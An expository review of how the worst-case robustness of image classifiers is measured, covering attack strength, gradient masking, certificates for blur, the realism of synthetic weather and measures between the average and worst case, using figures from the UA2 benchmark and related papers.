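One misclassified member of the perturbation set is enough to prove that a classifier fails on an image. If an attack finds no error, the classifier may still be unsafe on that image, because the search may have missed one. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a stronger search can lower that limit.

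A lower limit requires a certificate, which is a proof that no member of the perturbation set causes an error. For the same model, images and perturbation set,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 60 of 100 images, and a certificate proves that no allowed corruption can fool it on 25 of the others. The remaining 15 are undecided, so worst-case accuracy is between 25% and 40%.

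UA2 and the other optimised scores in the previous section are upper limits. In version 1 of their paper (August 2019), Kaufmann and colleagues reported that optimisation was difficult for Elastic, Fog, Gabor and Snow. They were "not confident that PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation" for these four, though PGD still gave a strong attack in most cases.

### More steps and new random seeds

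One simple check is to run the attack for more steps. Version 1 of the paper reports only minor differences between 50 and 200 steps. In version 4, Kaufmann and colleagues show that average accuracy over the eight UA2 attacks falls as the number of steps grows.

If accuracy stops falling as the attack takes more steps, a different search may still lower it further. Accuracy can also start falling again if the same search runs for longer. Version 1 cites a finding by Haifeng Qian and Mark Wegman (2019) that a model trained against L∞ attacks also appeared robust to L2 attacks, but turned out to be much less so when PGD ran for a million steps.

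Another check is to repeat the attack with new random starting values. Across five seeds, the UA2 of the L2-trained ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.04 points, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary model. The score is therefore repeatable, but we learn little from this about how many errors each run misses.

To see why, suppose that luck alone decided whether the model classified each attacked image correctly. The L2-trained model's accuracy under the JPEG attack is 39.7%, for example, so each image would have a 39.7% chance of being classified correctly in any one run. Over 50,000 images the luck would average out, and UA2 would vary by only about 0.05 points between seeds. Yet an attacker who ran all five seeds and kept the most harmful result for each image would reduce UA2 from 13.9% to about 0.1%.

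Real attacks are surely more consistent than this, since some images are harder to attack than others. Kaufmann and colleagues do not report the share of images that survive all five runs, which would be more informative.

### Random search compared with gradients

In version 4, random search with 1,000 forward passes (runs of the classifier) per image left a mean accuracy of 74.1%, while a gradient attack left 7.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues don't name the model or dataset for this comparison.

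The model is probably not the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. That model gets only 55.2% of images right after a single random draw of the latent variables, and its accuracy should be lower still under the most harmful of 1,000 draws. The other ImageNet models with published unoptimised scores don't fit well either. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny comes closest to the random-search figure, with 74.7% after one random draw, but its optimised score is 12.2%. The comparison may come from CIFAR-10 instead, where an ordinary network has a UA2 of 7.4%.

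For every model, gradient attacks found far more errors than random draws did, probably with less compute. On ImageNet, the eight attacks take 80 to 100 steps, each with one forward pass and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

The comparison cannot show how close 7.2% is to the true worst case, because random search works poorly when there are many latent variables. We also cannot tell how much the 1,000 draws changed the score, because this model's unoptimised score is missing.

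### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead the attack, so that the model looks more robust than it is. An extreme case is a classifier that first rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. The gradient of the loss is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. But a small change that pushes some pixels across a rounding boundary may still change the classifier's answer.

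High confidence can have a similar effect. With two labels, let m be the correct label's lead over the wrong one, measured in the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss and its slope are

$$\ell = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At a lead of 2, the slope is about −0.12. At a lead of 20, it is about −0.000000002, so small that rounding errors can exceed it. An attack that minimizes m directly avoids this problem, because the slope of its objective does not shrink as confidence grows.

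AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein (2020), guards against such failures by combining different searches. One attack, APGD-CE, increases the cross-entropy loss but adjusts the step size during the search. Another, APGD-T, targets several wrong labels in turn and uses a loss based on differences between the model's raw scores.

### The case of DINOv2

Because DINOv2 did so well against PGD, Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it with stronger pixel attacks. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet at three L∞ limits, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for comparison:

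| Attack | Limit | ResNet-50, L∞ adversarial training | DINOv2 ViT-base | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 46.8% | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| PGD | 4/255 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 15.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 23.9% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| APGD-CE | 2/255 | 46.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| APGD-CE | 4/255 | 37.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| APGD-CE | 8/255 | 22.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| APGD-CE and APGD-T | 2/255 | 43.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
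| APGD-CE and APGD-T | 4/255 | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| APGD-CE and APGD-T | 8/255 | 18.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 4/255, the large DINOv2 model's accuracy was 15.3% against PGD and 0.0% against the combined attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues call the combination AutoAttack, although their results list only two of the suite's four attacks. The other two could not have lowered DINOv2's accuracy, which was already zero, but they might have lowered ResNet-50's further.

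The PGD results alone give reason to doubt that the attack found the worst case. When the limit quadruples from 2/255 to 8/255, ResNet-50's accuracy falls by about half, as one would expect when the attacker has much more freedom. The large DINOv2 model loses only 2.3 points, so PGD was evidently failing on its surviving images for some reason other than the tight limit.

On ImageNet, replacing PGD with APGD-CE removes nearly all of DINOv2's apparent robustness, even though both attacks use the cross-entropy loss. Poor step sizes may therefore explain much of PGD's failure. On the 100-class subset, the large model kept 39.7% accuracy against PGD at 4/255, 17.3% against APGD-CE and 0.0% once APGD-T was added, so changing the loss and targets mattered more there than on full ImageNet.

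The stronger attacks also reversed the ranking of two models on that subset. At 8/255, PGD left DINOv2 with 37.7% accuracy and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 15.7%. Under the combined attacks, DINOv2 had 0.0% and ResNet-50 had 13.6%.

DINOv2's first place on UA2 is also uncertain, because UA2 relies on PGD too. DINOv2 scores 27.7%, compared with 25.8% for the adversarially trained ViT-base in second place. If a better search reduced only DINOv2's accuracy under the JPEG attack, from 14.3% to zero, its UA2 would fall to 25.9% and its lead would almost disappear. Such a drop is plausible because the JPEG attack closely resembles a pixel attack.

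But the pixel results do not refute the ranking. Stronger searches might lower ViT-base's score too, and much of DINOv2's advantage comes from Kaleidoscope and Elastic, which work differently from pixel attacks. To settle the question, researchers would need to run a stronger search on the latent variables of all eight corruptions. APGD should be adaptable to this, since the latent variables also have L2 or L∞ limits.

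Transfer attacks can also detect masking. If images optimised against one model fool a second model more often than an attack on the second model's own gradients does, those gradients are probably misleading. In the test on 1,000 images, Kaufmann and colleagues attacked four models with each of the eight corruptions. In all 32 cases, the direct attack reduced accuracy more than any transfer attack did. This is mildly reassuring for those four models, but the test did not include DINOv2.

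### When trying many settings works better than gradients

Gradients can also fail when nothing is masking them. Engstrom and colleagues wrote rotations and shifts as a differentiable function and ran PGD for 200 steps, each covering 1% of the allowed range. They compared it with random draws and with their grid of 775 combinations. These are the accuracies of ordinary networks on three datasets:

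| Dataset | One random draw | PGD, 200 steps | Worst of 10 random draws | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as much harm as one random draw. Ten random draws did far more harm and did not require access to the model's gradients.

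Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images and found many low peaks. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stays there, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives little guidance. The angles that fooled the ImageNet classifier often formed several separate ranges, and it classified the image correctly at the angles between them.

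Having only three variables seems to make the worst case harder to find. An attack on pixels can move in more than 150,000 directions, so it can usually find one that raises the loss. In earlier work on pixel attacks, PGD runs from different starting points tended to reach similar losses.

The small number of variables also makes a grid search practical. One layer of Perlin noise has 162 variables, so a grid with only two values for each would have about 6 × 10⁴⁸ combinations.

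A grid still gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because an error may lie between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested some models on a finer grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts. Accuracy was only slightly lower than on the coarser grid, so the coarser grid had found most of the errors that the finer one found.

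For a few corruptions, a program can try every setting and find the exact worst case. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that the size of a blur kernel is a whole number no larger than the image. If the size is the only variable, a 224 × 224 image has at most 223 blurred versions, with kernels from 2 × 2 to 224 × 224. A classifier that gets all of them right is certain to withstand that kind of blur on that image.

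### Certificates for blur

When a blur can vary continuously, a verifier can cover all its settings at once. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use a single variable z that runs from no blur at 0 to full blur at 1. Their 3 × 3 kernel for diagonal motion blur is

$$P(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & z/3 \\ 0 & 1-2z/3 & 0 \\ z/3 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

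Applying this kernel mixes the sharp image with a fully blurred copy. The Blur attack in version 4 uses the same kind of mixture, but with a separate weight for each pixel.

Every pixel of the blurred image is a linear function of z, so Brückner and Lomuscio can put a small layer that converts z into the blurred image in front of the classifier. A standard verifier then computes bounds on the output scores over a range of z. If these bounds guarantee that the correct label scores highest for every z in the range, the image is certified.

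The limits are often too loose at first, and the verifier then splits the range. Suppose the correct label's lead is

$$m(z) = 1 - \max(0,\, z-0.3) - \max(0,\, 0.7-z)$$

For z between 0 and 1, each "max" term can reach 0.7. A verifier that treats the two terms separately can only prove that the lead is at least 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is too low to show whether the classifier is correct. If the verifier splits the range at 0.5, the terms are at most 0.2 and 0.7 for z between 0 and 0.5, so the lead is at least 0.1. The lead is also at least 0.1 for z between 0.5 and 1, so one split is enough to prove that the classifier is correct for every z.

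Brückner and Lomuscio tested a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters on 50 CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly without blur. These are the numbers of images they certified:

| Kernel size | Range of z | Box blur | Diagonal motion blur (45°) | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0 to 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 × 3 | 0 to 1 | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| 9 × 9 | 0 to 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 9 × 9 | 0 to 1 | 10 | 17 | 40 |

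For every remaining image, the verifier found a setting that caused an error. No case ran out of time, so the upper and lower limits are equal and the worst-case results are exact for these 50 images. They are less precise as estimates for all of CIFAR-10, because the standard error with 50 images can be as high as seven percentage points.

Using a single variable made this possible. An earlier method by Mallek Mziou-Sallami and Faouzi Adjed (2022) covers every kernel of a given size whose weights lie between 0 and 1. It lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and lightest values in its neighbourhood, so it also includes images that no single blur could produce. When Brückner and Lomuscio applied it to the same ResNet-18, it certified none of the 50 images, even with a 3 × 3 kernel. The errors it found may come from those images, so they do not show that the network is vulnerable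 to ordinary blur.

Haze of uniform thickness is easy to express in the same way. *DeepCert* (2021) mixes each pixel with a fixed mist colour, so the image is a linear function of the haze level. Brückner and Lomuscio report that *DeepCert* formally verified haze but tested blur and contrast only empirically.

More realistic formulas may contain operations that verifiers do not support. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, replaces the manufacturer's blur formula with a small neural network that approximates it and has four adjustable inputs. The verifier can then analyse this network and the detector together. The proof applies to the approximation, so its value for the original blur depends on how accurate the approximation is. *veriFIRE* describes the difference as negligible compared with the sensor's own noise.

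### Certificates from random blurring

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer, without analysing the inside of the network. The certificate applies to this voting procedure rather than to the original classifier. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended the method from pixel changes to corruptions such as blur, brightness and rotation.

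Gaussian blur suits this approach because two blurs in a row equal one stronger blur. If their variances (the squares of their spreads) are α and β, the result has variance α + β. Suppose the attacker chooses α and the voting procedure then adds a random β from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. The attacker's blur shifts the distribution of total blur, and no amount of blur becomes more than e^{λα} times as likely as before. If a share p of the votes was correct without the attack, the share of wrong votes is now at most

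$$e^{\lambda\alpha}(1-p)$$

The correct label keeps its majority as long as this is below one half, which gives

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

For example, if 99% of the votes are correct and the random blur has a mean variance of 4, the certificate covers blur attacks with a variance of up to about 15.6, or a spread of about four pixels. In practice, the share of correct votes, p, is estimated from a limited number of blurred copies, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

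Rotation is harder because it requires interpolating between pixels, so two rotations of 10 degrees do not give quite the same image as one of 20 degrees. Li and colleagues sampled many angles and calculated how much the interpolation error can grow between them. They certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for all rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

This figure and the 31.42% that Engstrom and colleagues measured on their grid are not bounds on the same quantity, because their study tested a different classifier and allowed shifts as well as rotations.

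Smoothing can handle large networks because it uses only their outputs, though it has to run them many times per image. However, the corruptions that Li and colleagues certify have only a few variables, as does the blur that Brückner and Lomuscio test. The Snow and Elastic attacks in UA2 have far more. Kaufmann and colleagues provide no certificates for their eight attacks, so DINOv2's true worst-case score could be anywhere from 0% to 27.7%.

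## Do optimised corruptions tell us how a model will fare in real conditions?

Optimised corruptions only partly tell us how a model will fare in real conditions. If a gradient search finds fog that fools a classifier, then the perturbation set contains harmful fog, but a real camera may never photograph fog like that. To judge whether the failure matters, we need to know whether people can still recognise the object, whether real weather or a real lens could produce the image, and whether the image would occur without an adversary.

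### Can people still recognise the image?

A wrong answer counts fairly against a classifier only if the right answer is still visible in the image. In version 4, Kaufmann and colleagues checked this with paid raters from an online platform. Each rater saw an image and either chose a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted. They told raters that one of the labels was correct and asked them to use the "corrupted" option only when necessary. Four people rated each image, spending about four seconds each, and the majority answer counted. The last column of the table is what remains after the other two.

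| Images | Correct | Too corrupted or ambiguous | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% |

The raters' accuracy averages 90.75% across the eight attack rows, although the average printed in version 4 is 91.2%. Without Glitch, the outlier, the average is 92.3%. The raters could not name the object in about one Glitch image in five, so some of the models' errors under Glitch are excusable. The gap between the raters and the ordinary ResNet-50 is still wide, since the model got only 0.4% of Glitch images right.

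The "corrupted" column is hard to interpret. Raters chose that option more often for clean images than for images from six of the eight attacks, so they probably did not use it consistently.

People also had an easier task than the models, which had to choose among 1,000 categories. Version 4 gives the number of categories for people as 200 in one place and 100 in another. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images from what appear to be the same 200 categories. Its error rate was 7.9%, compared with 23.9% for all 1,000. ResNet-50's accuracy under attack would probably be higher with fewer categories too, though it would be rising from only 1.6%.

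The study covered only the eight UA2 attacks at the middle distortion size, so it did not test whether people can recognise objects through optimised fog or blur. Recognising an object also does not show that the image is realistic. Raters named 93.0% of the objects behind Kaleidoscope's coloured polygons, which do not look like weather. Researchers could test realism by asking people to tell images with optimised snow apart from photographs taken in real snow.

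Researchers can also compare measurements of synthetic images with those of real photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, uses this method to set the strength of its synthetic rain and snow. For each kind of weather, it uses two appearance statistics that distinguish bad weather from clear conditions. At every severity level, the statistics must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their values in real photographs. Applying the same limits to an attack would rule out snow that is far too bright or dense, but the attack could still put the brightest flakes wherever they did the most harm.

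### Could real weather or a real camera produce the image?

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the standard optical model:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1-t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

R is the clean image, A is the colour of the light that the fog scatters, and t is the share of light from the scene that reaches the camera. That share depends on the distance d and the fog's thickness β. If β is 0.02 per metre, 67% of the light from a dog 20 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 14% of the light from trees 100 metres away.

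This formula assumes evenly distributed fog, and real fog can be patchy. Even in patchy fog, the trees just beside the dog's outline must look at least as foggy as the dog. Their light crosses the fog between the trees and the dog, then nearly all the fog in front of the dog. The Fog attack in version 4 has no information about distance, so it can thicken the fog over the dog and clear it from the trees.

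Many random corruptions ignore distance too. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), which tests programs that map the contents of aerial images, imitates fog by blending every pixel with the same light grey. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* uses a patchy mask for its street scenes, but the mask does not depend on distance either. Ignoring distance matters more in an attack, because a gradient search will hide a near object and leave its background clear whenever doing so raises the loss, while a random mask will do this only by chance.

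The Blur attack in version 4 rightly lets blur vary across a picture, as real blur does. In a real photograph, though, the variation depends on the scene. When a camera moves sideways, near objects smear more than distant ones, and a lens blurs objects according to their distance from the plane of focus. The Blur attack can blur a dog's head and leave its body fairly sharp even if both are equally far away, although its smoothing filter makes the change gradual.

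Kar and colleagues build blur from the geometry of the scene. For out-of-focus blur, they divide the scene into layers by distance, blur each layer by the appropriate amount and recombine the layers. For motion blur, they move a virtual camera through a three-dimensional copy of the scene and combine the views. ImageNet has no distance measurements, so they estimate distances from each photograph with a neural network called MiDaS.

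An attack could use the same methods with far fewer variables. For uniform fog, it would adjust only β and the colour A, and for focus blur, little more than the focal distance and the size of the lens opening. Trying a grid of values could find nearly the worst setting. Worst-case accuracy would usually be higher than under the Fog or Blur attack, because the search would exclude physically impossible images.

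Even carefully simulated blur differs somewhat from real blur. *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (2022) describes a dataset that pairs each blurred photograph with a sequence of sharp ones, so that researchers can compare real blur with blur made from the sharp frames. The paper's improved simulation, which includes overexposed areas and the camera's image processing, greatly improved the removal of real blur, but a gap remained between training on simulated blur and training on real blur.

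### Do random synthetic corruptions predict real ones?

Unrealistic pictures could still be a useful test if models that do well on them also do well in real conditions. Researchers have mostly used random corruptions to study whether this is the case.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the team subtracted this effect. They fitted a curve β that predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on a new test from its accuracy on the standard one. (This β has nothing to do with fog.) A model's effective robustness is its distance above the curve:

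$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

The main new test was ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had earlier collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to Lp attacks.

These correlations are evidence against using synthetic corruptions as a measure of general robustness, but they don't show whether synthetic blur predicts real blur, because ImageNetV2 is not a collection of foggy or blurred pictures. Taori and colleagues also point out that averaging over many corruptions may hide a few useful ones. Brightness and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors, though no single corruption predicted results on all the natural tests.

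Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on 1,000 real blurry photographs, which they found by searching Flickr for ImageNet categories together with the word "blurry". According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which reports the same experiment, all four methods that helped on ImageNet-C (larger models, self-attention layers, varied data augmentation and pretraining on more data) also helped on these photographs. None reliably helped on a set of clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion. Robustness to synthetic corruptions therefore seems to predict robustness to similar real damage better than robustness to other changes.

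The best evidence for weather comes from *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025). The team studied segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, trained on ordinary street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes images at severity 3 and compared the models' scores on these images with their scores on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

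| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | all ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

How a corruption looks is an unreliable sign of which weakness it tests. Synthetic snow looks different from real snow, but in a straight-line fit it accounts for about 75% (the squared correlation) of the variation between models in real snow. Synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation in real fog, and synthetic frost is a better guide to real fog than synthetic fog is. In *CrowdCC*, the effects of lens flare and haze on models had a rank correlation of 0.944, although the two corruptions look unlike each other.

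*SemSegBench &amp; DetecBench* (2025) concludes from the same kind of comparison that researchers do not need to collect pictures in real bad weather. The fog result is a good reason to doubt this, since someone choosing a model for foggy roads would learn little from its score in synthetic fog. A high correlation also does not show how much performance models lose in real conditions. If every model lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 40 in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect.

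Agnihotri and colleagues also recorded each model's lowest score among the 15 corruption types, which tracked the ACDC results slightly better than the average did. But they didn't search for the worst instance of each type, so this isn't evidence that optimised corruptions predict real weather. A direct test would be to run a fog attack on the same models and check whether accuracy under optimised fog predicts accuracy in real fog better than 0.349.

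Taori and colleagues tested a natural form of worst case. They used sets of similar-looking video frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst within a 20-frame neighbourhood. On two video datasets, models with Lp adversarial training were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points above the trend, so training against worst-case pixel changes gave some protection against small natural changes. But these models started from lower clean accuracy. Among ResNet-50s, their accuracy on the worst frames was still 8.5 and 0.7 points below that of the ordinary model.

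### Does the damage carry over to other models?

Weather does not depend on a classifier's gradients, so if an optimised corruption harms only the model under attack, natural weather is unlikely to reproduce that harm. The transfer attacks in version 4 allow a partial check of whether the harm is limited to that model. Kaufmann and colleagues optimised the eight UA2 corruptions against one model, then tested the same images on three others. Each figure below is an average over the eight corruptions, on 1,000 images.

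| Model tested | Random | Optimised on ResNet-50 | Optimised on ViT-small | Optimised on ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | Optimised on Swin-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 13.2% (direct) | 43.2% | 42.1% | 37.0% |
| ViT-small | 69.2% | 60.0% | 6.5% (direct) | 57.3% | 53.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 74.7% | 67.7% | 67.3% | 12.2% (direct) | 65.3% |
| Swin-small, L∞ adversarial training | 58.2% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 21.4% (direct) |

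ConvNeXt-V2-tiny loses 63 points when the attack targets it, but only 7 when the attack targets ResNet-50. About 11% of the extra damage from optimisation carries over. Across the twelve pairs of different models, this share ranges from 11% to 45%, so most of the extra damage is specific to the model under attack.

Snow is an exception. ResNet-50 is 74.8% accurate in random snow and 3.1% accurate in snow optimised against it. In snow optimised against the other three models, its accuracy is between 29.2% and 38.1%, which is still more than half of the full drop. This is probably because the attack makes the snow heavier, which lowers any model's accuracy.

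Transferred snow is therefore a rough control for severity. It should be about as heavy as snow from a direct attack, but the attack optimised it against a different network. For snow that heavy, 29% to 38% is probably a better estimate of ResNet-50's accuracy than 3.1%. It may still be too low, because networks share some weaknesses that the attack can exploit.

JPEG damage transfers much less. ResNet-50's accuracy was 74.3% with random JPEG changes, between 61.8% and 70.1% with transferred ones, and 0.0% under direct attack. For Wood and Kaleidoscope, transferred corruptions did barely more harm than random ones, and Swin-small was slightly more accurate under transferred Wood than under random Wood. Version 4 states that transfer attacks consistently do more harm than random corruptions, which is true of the average over the eight attacks but not of every attack.

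### Which attackers are realistic?

Some systems do face people who want them to fail. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classify attackers by what they may submit:

- an image they did not choose, with a change that nobody can detect
- an image they did not choose, with any change that preserves its content
- any image that looks genuine
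- any image that carries a required message, such as an advertisement
- any image at all

Small Lp attacks come closest to the case where an attacker must make changes nobody can notice, for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no compelling real example. Optimised snow fits the case where the changes can be visible as long as they preserve the image's content, and this does happen in practice. For example, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright checks, and their viewers tolerate the damage as long as they can follow the fight.

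Such attackers have simpler options than optimising snowflakes. Gilmer and colleagues discuss the common example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, and point out that knocking the sign over is easier and always works. A driver who wants to avoid a traffic camera could use a corruption as an attack by putting fake mud on the licence plate, without needing gradients to choose where it goes.

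There is little evidence that real attackers compute gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry and could not identify any attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems, whose gradients outsiders cannot see. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on various systems and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice.

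This evidence is limited because successful attackers have good reason to hide their methods, and because network intrusion is a poor guide to image recognition. Many of the image models in version 4 are free to download, so someone attacking a product built on one of them could compute that model's gradients. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of online advertisers who alter the pixels of their advertisements to get past ad blockers.

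An attacker without gradients can also try random corruptions until one causes an error. Gilmer and colleagues drew lines at random angles across images of handwritten digits and tested them on the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, then the strongest defence for that dataset. Half of the attacks caused an error within about six tries. Testing a single random corruption therefore understates the threat from such an attacker, though a full gradient search may overstate it.

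An attacker may succeed without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the model makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training makes it easier if it lowers clean accuracy. In version 4, the ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, and the L2-trained one 43.9%.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, gives a different view in the same paper. He argues that errors which attackers can easily find and repeat deserve extra weight, and that designers should estimate how often an attacker will be present. Version 4's figures show what such an estimate would involve. Let q be the share of images that come from an attacker using the UA2 corruptions, and suppose all other images are clean. The ordinary and L2-trained ResNet-50s are equally accurate when

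$$76.1(1-q) + 1.6q = 56.1(1-q) + 13.9q$$

which gives a q of about 0.62. The L2-trained model makes fewer errors only if attackers supply more than 62% of the images. If an error on an attacked image costs ten times as much as any other error, the threshold falls to about 14%.

### What random tests can miss

Kar and colleagues argue that most real failures come from natural changes rather than an adversary. Average-case accuracy is therefore more relevant than worst-case accuracy for a weather camera or a wildlife survey. But a benchmark can only approximate average-case accuracy, because nobody can be certain how often each corruption occurs in the real world, as *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes.

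Random tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 random foggy images. At 95% confidence, its true error rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 vehicles each taking ten pictures a second would make about 10,800 errors on the 36 million images they take in one foggy hour. Successive frames look alike, so the errors could come in runs long enough to affect how a vehicle drives. A gradient search might find an example of the failure in 100 steps for engineers to study.

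A high worst-case score would be very informative. If a model withstood every image in a set that included all realistic fog, it would also withstand real fog, regardless of how likely each pattern was. The 2023 scores are far too low to assure us of that. A low score is harder to interpret, because an attack gives the same result whether random fog would cause the error once in 1,000 images or once in a trillion.

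## Is there a useful measure between the average and the worst case?

A measure between the average and the worst case is useful if researchers can say how likely each corruption is. Average-case accuracy can hide rare failures, while worst-case accuracy does not reflect how rare they are. Intermediate measures either give rare failures less weight or exclude those below a chosen frequency. So far, researchers have tested these measures mainly on pixel noise.

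### A scale from the mean to the maximum

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, work with the loss instead of accuracy. For a corruption A(x, δ) of one image, their measure is

$$\|\ell\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(f(A(x,\delta)),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

which they then average over images. At q = 1, this is the mean loss over random corruptions. As q grows, the highest losses dominate, and in the limit the measure equals the maximum loss that an attack searches for. (This q has nothing to do with the p in Lp attacks, which limits the size of δ.)

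For example, suppose a classifier has a loss of 10 under one fog pattern and 0.1 under all others. The measure depends on how often the bad pattern occurs:

| Frequency of the bad pattern | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 6.31 | 9.55 | 9.95 |
| 1 in a million | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.51 | 8.71 | 9.86 |

At q = 10 the rarer failure counts for much less, but at q = 1,000 its rarity hardly matters.

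The obvious way to estimate the measure is to draw random corruptions and average the qth powers of their losses. This works for small q. For large q, nearly the whole average comes from rare, high losses that random draws tend to miss. Rice and colleagues therefore use path sampling, which draws each corruption with a probability proportional to its usual probability times ℓᵗ, and raises t from 0 to q as it goes. The estimate is the geometric mean of the sampled losses, because

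$$\ln \|\ell\|_q = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_t[\ln \ell]\,dt$$

where 𝔼ₜ is the average over draws made at that value of t. If the bad fog pattern has a frequency of 1 in 100, it makes up 1% of draws at t = 0, 50% at t = 1 and 99% at t = 2.

When the corruption is differentiable, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces these draws by combining gradient steps with random momentum. It samples settings in proportion to their weight, whereas PGD only searches for a high loss. For corruptions without gradients, Rice and colleagues make small random changes and accept or reject each one according to its effect on the loss.

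The main experiment on CIFAR-10 used uniform random noise of up to 0.03, added to every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows path-sampling estimates for three networks, with the loss under a PGD attack in the last column. Lower values are better.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
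| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network has the highest mean loss, but its loss barely rises with q. It does better than the ordinary network at q = 10 and better than the noise-trained one at q = 100. Average-case and worst-case rankings also differed in Kaufmann and colleagues' results, but varying q shows roughly where the order changes.

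When q is large, the estimate depends heavily on the estimation method. At q = 1,000, the estimate for the ordinary network was 1.216 from 500 random draws and 4.991 from path sampling with a similar number of steps.

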